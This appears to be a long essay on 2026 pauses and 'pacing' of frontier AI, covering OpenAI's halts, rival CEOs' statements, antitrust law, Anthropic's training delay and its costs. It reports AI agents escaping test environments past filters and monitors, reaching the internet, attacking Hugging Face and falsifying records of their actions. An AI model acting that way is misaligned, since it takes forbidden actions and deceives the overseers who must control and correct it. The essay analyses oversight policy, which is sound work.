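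That agreement would be harder to reach in Shlegeris's scenario. An escape through a badly configured filter has an identifiable cause, and engineers can fix it within days. If a company discovers that its model has been working against it, nobody may know how to fix the problem or how long finding a fix will take. The model would also be doing much of the company's research by then, so stopping it would halt far more work than the 2026 pauses did.

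### A precedent for a longer stop?

The case for treating the pauses as a precedent is quite strong. OpenAI halted its most capable training while rivals were close behind and resumed only after it had met safety conditions, which should count as evidence against Dickens. The company had little political encouragement. Condon reports that during the September halt, President Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

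Preparation also helped. OpenAI had decided before it built Astra that a Critical model would need safeguards during development. It applied this rule when the tests came back, although its framework also contained an exception for competition from less careful rivals. Before the September halt, OpenAI had written down two assumptions on which the safety of its training depended: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. Once an agent got through, the company could no longer rely on that argument. Stating such assumptions in advance makes it harder for a developer's leaders to explain away a failure, as Shlegeris expected them to do.

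OpenAI also gained practice at pausing, which Grace considers one of the main benefits of an early pause. It now knows which work it can stop and how quickly, and it has said it expects to "hit pause" again.

However, the pauses were short, taking up at most 25 days of the ten weeks between the discovery of the break-in and the restart in October. In Bostrom's scenario, a pause of months was warranted even at a starting risk of 20 percent. A developer can stop for 25 days without losing its place in the market, so OpenAI never had to risk being overtaken for the sake of safety.

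Pausing was also in OpenAI's own interest. An AI company whose agents break into other companies' computers faces angry victims, lawsuits and new regulation, so even a developer that cared only about profit would have wanted to repair its systems before continuing. OpenAI gave up only a few weeks of progress. A developer that paused for a year near human level would give up far more. It would also find the danger harder to demonstrate to investors, and much of that danger would fall on people outside the company.

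The restarts are the weakest part of the precedent. In early July OpenAI judged that it could safely resume its tests, and within days agents had broken out again. In August it resumed training under stronger controls, and in September another agent reached the internet. The September escape did much less harm and the company reacted far more quickly, but OpenAI had still overestimated its defenses twice. A developer that falls further behind its competitors each week has an incentive to believe it has fixed the problem, and wrongly believing this would be much more dangerous with a human-level system.

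Waiting for an incident is risky too. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents in July were already experimenting with false records of their actions. If more capable models learn to hide their misbehavior, a developer that pauses only after catching misbehavior may never pause. A late pause would have to begin when a model becomes capable enough, before it has done anything wrong. The Astra slowdown is a better precedent for this than either of the wider pauses, because test results alone were enough to require it.

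The pauses refute the strongest version of the objection, that no leading developer will interrupt valuable training while others continue. OpenAI has not shown that it would give up months of progress alone, so the more important version of the objection remains. Its policy proposals suggest that it does not plan to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed pacing, relies on joint action by developers and on governments to change the developers' incentives.

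Outsiders may at least be able to check the next restart. In November OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models' alignment and its safeguards and monitoring. If these evaluators had been there in August, they might have found the gap in the filter before an agent did.

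## The rival companies' joint call to slow down, September 2026

Both times OpenAI paused, its rivals kept training. On September 12, 2026, between the two pauses, the leaders of four competing developers said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. A joint slowdown would remove much of the commercial pressure that Dickens describes. But the four had agreed only on the general aim, and antitrust law made it risky to agree on specifics.

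### What AI company staff asked for in July

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signature list saved that day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

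The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted these tools to exist before anyone needed them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or ask for a law that would let officials order a company to stop. The statement does not list the tools. Jason Wolfe, a signer from OpenAI, said developers would first tell the public and policymakers more about their training runs and their internal use of new models. Countries would then need a way to verify that others were keeping to an agreement.

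OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By one count, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was absent.

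Mowshowitz thinks the request won so many signatures because people could support it without believing it was time to slow down or agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, found it too soft for the same reason. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this sharply over whether it would collapse. He also noticed that "emerging risks" could mean agents breaking out of a test environment or machines replacing humanity. A few weeks of repairs might satisfy someone worried about the first, while someone worried about the second might want a halt of many years. Anyone designing an actual slowdown has to settle this disagreement, which the signers could postpone in July.

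### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Less than seven weeks later, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should already be improving their models more slowly.

He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of ability.

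This is close to Bostrom's argument for a safety windfall, except that Amodei believes the windfall has already begun, before human-level AI exists. If he is right, there is less reason to save all of the delay for later. His dismissal of a pause in 2023 is also open to question, because extra time has uses beyond laboratory research. Outside inspection, new laws and agreements with China all take years to arrange, and governments could have started on them while models were still weak.

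Two developments had changed his mind about the pace of AI development. The first was that AI progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of more capable agents with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He urged all developers to act as if the incident had happened to them.

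He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

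According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other.

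Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He also accepted that democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Pacing and pausing both use up a lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies continue at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, their lead lasts six months. If they work at half speed, it lasts twelve. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months when the leader works at a fraction *s* of its rival's speed. Pacing makes the lead last longer, but either way the leader gives up the same six months of progress. Unless China slows down too, any lead that companies use up by pacing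 now won't be available for a pause at human level, so advocates of a late pause might reasonably prefer to save it.

### Nine hours of agreement

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei's essay, which he published at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, although he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

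The agreement was less sudden than it looked, because Pachocki had written earlier that month that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The companies also faced political pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and some members of Congress wanted much harsher measures. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

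None of the three replies included a rate of progress, a date or a condition for slowing down. Altman later said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases are expensive. A company could meet that definition of pacing and still advance faster than it did the year before. OpenAI had already met it before Altman endorsed the idea, because it was paying for extra monitoring after its August pause.

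### Why each company waits for the others

A company may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. The signers of the July statement cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

Anthropic, however, had written in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to cooperate once it is sure the other will. The table uses invented values to compare the two situations for one developer with one rival.

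| What happens | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| Only the rival slows down | 2 | 4 |
| Neither slows down | 1 | 1 |
| Only this developer slows down | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. In the assurance game, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is still worth 3*p* but racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

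More rivals make even the assurance game difficult. If a slowdown works only when four rivals all join, and each has an 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all four do is about 41 percent. The developer would then do better to race, even though it expects each rival to join. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no company stopped. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

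Embedded evaluators could raise *p* by letting each company learn whether the others had slowed down. That may be enough if Anthropic described the situation correctly. But in a prisoner's dilemma, evaluators would only expose cheating, and someone would still have to punish it.

The value of racing alone will probably also change. If the first owner of human-level AI could make enormous profits, the 2 in the table could rise toward 4, and companies that would have trusted each other in September 2026 might no longer do so. This is Dickens's objection applied to a coordinated pause, and it suggests that companies should reach a binding agreement while the reward for breaking it is still modest.

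### Why an agreement might be illegal

American antitrust law makes a binding agreement harder. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop and sell better products.

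Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines the legal risk of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have met agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, fall in between. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

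Safety may not work as a defense. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

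The first lawsuit came on September 18, six days after the essay, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argue that the four companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of September 12, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

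The case looks weak on the facts reported so far. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and three vague expressions of support for an essay don't commit anyone to much. They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, but it was a request to the government, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption, or to a company slowing down on its own. The suit may still discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a precise and enforceable agreement would give future plaintiffs the evidence that these plaintiffs lack.

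In his essay, Amodei had already asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have to attend. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to start work. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. President Trump rejected the wider calls for regulation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request for an exemption as a ruse.

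Felstead does not support a general exemption either. He wants a narrow mechanism for safety work that competitors could not use to hide ordinary collusion. In an earlier article for Lawfare, he proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked for protection for joint safety work. Such guidance would probably help companies share test results and safety methods. It would do less for an agreement to stop training, since it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at a stated capability threshold, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, but he considers it the least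 likely in the near term.

Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step, but it does not explain a failure to take the first, because any company could let in evaluators or delay its own next model without asking a competitor.

### The dissenters

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, made the same point late that Saturday by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. The dare is a fair test of sincerity, but Sacks had spent the day drawing attention to the argument that slowing down would help China, and a company that accepted the dare would be taking that risk.

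Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. In Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he argues that every developer has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. OpenAI's summer pause partly supports his argument, because it was also in the company's commercial interest. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and only if someone survives to sue, so it would be a poor safeguard against the kind of damage Amodei described.

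Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. He thought market forces made new laws unnecessary, and he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that some weeks earlier he had advised developers to pace themselves if they felt out of control. These positions are compatible, because Huang objects to a collective slowdown but leaves each company free to choose its own speed. He also suggested that the alarm over AI-driven hacking also serves as a sales pitch. Hsiao (2026) observes in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the developers their chips.

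In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues that companies should not set the pace of AI development. He accepts that competition is making AI more dangerous and that Amodei means what he writes. But he thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which he believes is winning the race, and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

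Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government that can impose enormous fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and the same data and skills as its employees, but a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. If the pay is equal, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

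METR's record in 2026 supports part of this. It publicly reported faults at OpenAI and questioned Anthropic's judgment about its research threshold, which a captured auditor would not do. But both companies controlled what METR could publish from their confidential material, and neither had to act on its findings. Evaluators without legal powers can tell the public that a company has broken its word, as long as the company keeps giving them access, but they cannot make it stop.

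Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took a position between the two camps. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he did not want a handful of developers to control the process.

### What the four had done by December

| Leader | Steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Committed to embedded evaluators; delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks |
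| Altman, OpenAI | Halted frontier training in late September after an agent reached the internet; began admitting embedded evaluators in November; postponed the company's stock market listing |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No publicly known delay; had already proposed an industry-funded standards body to test frontier models |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | No publicly known delay; had suggested that competitors spend a week or two testing each other's new models |

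Altman and Amodei, the two leaders Sacks had challenged, both took steps that delayed their companies. It is less clear how much the September appeal influenced them. OpenAI's halt began eight days after Altman's endorsement, but an escape triggered it, and the company had already paused once in August. Anthropic's delay follows more directly from Amodei's essay.

Musk's endorsement was the most surprising, but it seems to have changed the least. Three days later, Fortune reported that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. A company can add computing power and still train carefully, but a company preparing to slow down would not be expected to expand this way. Hassabis, by contrast, had proposed a design for an institution, modeled on American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body.

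A company could take any step in the table alone, but the limits on progress that Amodei wanted rivals to adopt together depended on the federal government. By December he was asking for more than a waiver. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's second essay proposed legislation that would cover embedded evaluators and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed it, the legislation would answer Karpf's complaint that the evaluators lacked government backing, and would solve much of the antitrust problem.

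## Anthropic's six-week training delay and the money at stake

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the largest stock market listing on record, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described what his company was now doing without waiting for the others. Because Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares, outsiders can estimate what a delay costs it, whereas they could only guess for OpenAI.

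### Delays to training, internal use and release

| Stage | What Anthropic delays | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January, at least six weeks | Customers keep using current models |
| Internal use | Each model that advances the frontier waits 14 days before it helps to improve later ones; one model's full deployment inside the company also came later than planned | Safety and security staff can use the new model at once |
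| Release | New frontier models stay off general sale until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse | Sales of current models |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, before the reinforcement learning that OpenAI interrupted in August. Amodei wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current models stay available throughout.

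The training delay is a short pause, but Amodei does not call it one. He still thinks a general halt is infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), he called the 14-day wait an experiment that may grow longer. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) calls all the voluntary steps experiments. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and because these steps are called experiments, it could drop any of them just as easily.

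The 14-day wait probably slows research only a little at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model let them work 20 percent faster, two weeks without it would lose them a little over two days of progress at the new speed. If it doubled their speed, they would lose a full week. The wait slows research more as each generation improves more on the last, which makes it a sensible brake on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants a longer wait, though, with the law requiring 60 to 90 days.

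For those two weeks, safety researchers but not capabilities researchers have the new model. Bostrom's late pause is similar, but its most productive part lasts almost four months.

Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a public sham. Embedded evaluators could settle the question, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

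The staff moves are harder to dismiss as an attempt to look careful, because Anthropic could have looked careful without moving its senior capabilities researchers. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, using its own models to find many of them.

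### What Anthropic had to lose

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes these figures from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

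Anthropic disclosed a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $47 billion in May, Quartz (2026) reported. By the end of October it had reached $81 billion, according to an analyst cited in 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed, and the offering raised $81 billion. At that price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion counting shares it may have to issue later, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) calls the "fully diluted" figure. In 2023, when it made its promise to pause, it was worth about $4 billion.

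Anthropic's obligations have grown too. By early November it had signed leases and purchase agreements worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, including about $121 billion for Google's cloud. About $70 billion of the total falls due within twelve months, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, partly because it rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice and high prices. But at the end of September, before the listing, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

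Anthropic can easily afford a six-week delay. A delay of years would be harder to afford, because the company signed those agreements expecting revenue from better models to cover them. During a pause it can use the computers to serve customers or do safety research, but it still has to pay for them. Ortutay expects Anthropic to run through its cash quickly unless it can raise more, so it depends on investors' confidence in its future growth.

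Those people have little direct power over it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Amodei and his six co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors who dislike a pause can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but they can't vote Amodei out. OpenAI's pauses did not test this form of preparation, which protects the person who decides to stop rather than specifying when stopping is required.

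### What a delay might cost

Suppose a developer about the size of Anthropic earns $80 billion a year from its existing models on the day it decides whether to pause. Without a pause, its annual revenue would rise by another $80 billion each year. This is close to Anthropic's pace between May and October. The other assumptions are invented:

- Half of the growth comes from new models. The other half comes from new customers and new uses for existing models, and it continues during the delay.
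- After the delay, new models add revenue at the same rate as before, but everything they earn arrives late.
- If rivals stop too, the developer loses no customers. If it stops alone, another 2 percent of its revenue moves to rivals in each month of the delay and does not come back.
- The calculation covers three years from the start of the delay. It counts revenue, not profit, and ignores inflation.

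With no delay, the developer takes in $600 billion over the three years: $240 billion at the starting rate and $360 billion from growth.

| Length of delay | Revenue lost if rivals also stop | Revenue lost if it stops alone | Annual revenue at the end of a delay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $14 billion (2%) | $30 billion (5%) | $82 billion |
| Six months | $55 billion (9%) | $118 billion (20%) | $88 billion |
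| Two years | $160 billion (27%) | $320 billion (53%) | $83 billion |

New models would have raised the developer's annual revenue by $40 billion each year, so a six-month delay leaves annual revenue $20 billion lower once it ends. Over the remaining two and a half years, this adds up to $50 billion. The developer loses another $5 billion during the delay itself, as the gap grows to $20 billion. If it stops alone, it also loses 12 percent of the $500 billion it would otherwise have taken in after the delay, which is $60 billion, plus about $3 billion during the delay.

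Even after pausing alone for two years, the developer in this example earns slightly more than when it stopped, which is not the collapse Dickens imagines. But without the pause it would have been earning $240 billion a year by then, and if it had signed contracts on that assumption, it might not be able to pay its bills.

The results depend heavily on how much of the growth comes from new models. If all of it did, the losses if rivals also stopped would double. How quickly customers leave is even less certain. A developer with a two-month lead might lose no customers in six weeks, while one already behind might lose its largest customers in a month. A straight line also fits the two-year case badly, because the market for a two-year-old model may vanish once rivals sell something far better.

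The main financial objection to a late pause is the loss of income the next model would add. If that model could do most intellectual work and added $400 billion a year instead of $40 billion, a six-month stop with rivals would cost $550 billion, even though existing models would earn as much as before.

A pause could also benefit shareholders by making it less likely that AI kills everyone. In Bostrom's scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, six months of work on a human-level system lowers that risk by about ten percentage points. Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.2 trillion just before the announcement and would be worth nothing if everyone died, so the reduction is worth about $120 billion to shareholders. That is more than twice the $55 billion cost in the table for a joint stop, and it excludes the value of the lives saved. The benefit would still exceed the cost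 near human level if the company's value had risen by the same proportion as the cost of stopping.

If a developer stops alone, however, the cost is about $118 billion, and the risk falls by much less than ten percentage points because rivals' models are as dangerous as before. Self-interest could therefore justify a joint stop of several months at a level of risk that Bostrom takes seriously, but it gives a company much less reason to stop first. An executive who thinks the risk is 1 percent would not find even the joint stop worthwhile.

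### What the share price can tell us

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). They closed at $106.45, up 15.9 percent, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The day's gain added roughly $190 billion to the value of the existing shares.

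The rise in Anthropic's shares that day doesn't show that investors reward caution, because it had other possible causes. 金融界 attributed the early rise to rumors that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and did not mention the delay. The whole market also rose, with the Nasdaq gaining 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Anthropic's shares had already climbed 10.98 percent on the previous trading day, before Amodei published anything (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)).

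Large swings were normal for the new stock. It closed 17 percent above the listing price on its first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell more than 10 percent on its second, amid a wider sell-off in AI shares (Dina 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The following week it dipped below $83.

The delay's likely effect is also too small to detect in movements of that size. In the example above, stopping alone for six weeks costs $30 billion in revenue, about 2.5 percent of Anthropic's market value, and shareholders would lose only the part that was profit. The actual move was a rise more than six times as large as that 2.5 percent. A 10 percent fall that day would have been just as hard to interpret.

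We can conclude at most that investors did not panic. This counts slightly against wolajacy's fear that a pause would scare off investors and cause an AI winter, and against the suggestion that a listed company would find it too hard to stop. But a six-week pause with a planned end, during which every current product stays on sale, is about the mildest an investor could face. One writer imagined Anthropic pausing at a more advanced stage, under strong evidence of danger, and losing perhaps $2 billion of its value every day.

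### What the rivals did

Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement, the process Anthropic was about to slow down, for the latest leap in its Gemini models. Google competes with Anthropic in developing AI, but it also stands to earn about $121 billion from Anthropic's cloud contract. A long pause at Anthropic would therefore help Google as an AI developer but might hurt its cloud business.

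Neither Google DeepMind nor SpaceXAI had publicly matched the delay by early December, though they had less than a week to respond. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI had already lost a comparable amount of time to its safety problems in the autumn. If so, the delay did little to set Anthropic back relative to its closest rival. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic felt freer to slow down because Chinese developers were falling behind, now that American companies had made it harder to train new models on the outputs of American ones.

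Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half of that lead. Amodei thinks American companies are usually at most six to twelve months ahead of China. The delay would use up only a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month lead.

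The commenter also gave a reason to slow down rather than stop. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60 percent if a less careful rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival carries on, the chance falls by 20 percentage points, so stopping alone is a bad bet even for someone who thinks the danger is enormous.

The calculation is sound if the two numbers are right, but the commenter assumed them, and the people who run an AI company are poor judges of them. Every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can reach the same conclusion, and then none of them stops. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a delay improves the odds. If a few months of work raised Anthropic's chance of success from 80 to 90 percent, and it still finished first, the delay would be well worth it. Anthropic made roughly that bet in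 November, for as long as it thought its lead allowed.

### Does stopping AI become stopping growth?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that the cost of a pause to society, not just to one company, will grow until a pause is hard to defend at all. Advocates of a pause often say they support technology and economic growth and make an exception only for AI, because its risks are unique. Barnett thinks this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more of that growth.

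Barnett's argument depends on AI becoming able to replace human labor. Today a company can buy more machines, but the number of people available to work with them grows slowly, so each extra machine eventually adds less. If AI can do people's work, the economy can use its output to make more AI workers as well as more machines, which then produce still more. In simple growth models, the economy then grows at ten times its present rate or faster. At that point, nearly all new technology and improvement in living standards would come from AI, so stopping AI would mean stopping technology in general. Barnett compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have looked like a limit on one invention but held back most of the inventions that followed.

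Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Stopping AI's contribution would remove a fifth of all growth if AI adds half a percentage point, and nine-tenths if it adds 18 points.

The economy is still far from the second situation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $15.6 billion higher than a year before, or about $62 billion over a full year. Even if Americans had paid all of it and it had all counted as American output, it would be about 0.2 percent of annual output of a little over $30 trillion. Other developers, data center construction and the gains of companies that use AI add to this figure. But a pause now would affect a modest part of American growth, while a pause at human level might affect most of it. Barnett means his argument as a reason not to pause, but it therefore also gives advocates of an early pause a reason to hurry.

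One reader of Barnett's post replied that economic growth would speed up even if nobody improved the basic intelligence of AI after 2027. The reader expected it to comfortably exceed 5 percent a year as companies adapted existing AI to robots and other uses. The reader also doubted that any proposed pause would be completely effective, and saw little in the post that counted against slowing AI down. The reader had once given growth a high priority but now cared less about it, because growth above 10 percent a year looked close to inevitable.

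A reader predicted that robots would replace at least a tenth of manual labor by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027, arguing that current AI is intelligent enough and the remaining engineering problems are ordinary. Barnett was confident that this would not happen, with or without a pause. He also pointed out that most advocates of a pause want to limit the supply of AI chips, which would make training robots more expensive too. The limits would affect robotics less than language models, because robotics depends more on data than on computing power. But one of the main ways to collect that data is to simulate robots on computers, which requires the same chips.

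The economic cost depends on the kind of pause. A limit on chips would slow both the next model and the adaptation of existing models to new uses. A halt to frontier training alone would cost much less because companies, like the developer in the earlier example, could keep earning from the models they have and find new uses for them. It would also be harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to check what a data center is computing, not just count its chips. Neither kind costs as much as Barnett suggests if it lasts for months, because a temporary pause delays growth, whereas he mostly writes about stopping development.

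Barnett also rejects the idea that the risk is unique. He argues that the spread of farming would have felt like the end of the world to a tribe of hunter-gatherers. Many tribes did end, through war, slavery and replacement, but the world went on with other people in it. He expects digital minds to have most of the future's relationships and make most of its discoveries, and he thinks that equating humanity's end with the end of the world may come to look as narrow as doing the same for one tribe. He predicts peaceful coexistence and would consider violence by AI a terrible tragedy, but he is happy to accept the risk in exchange for progress.

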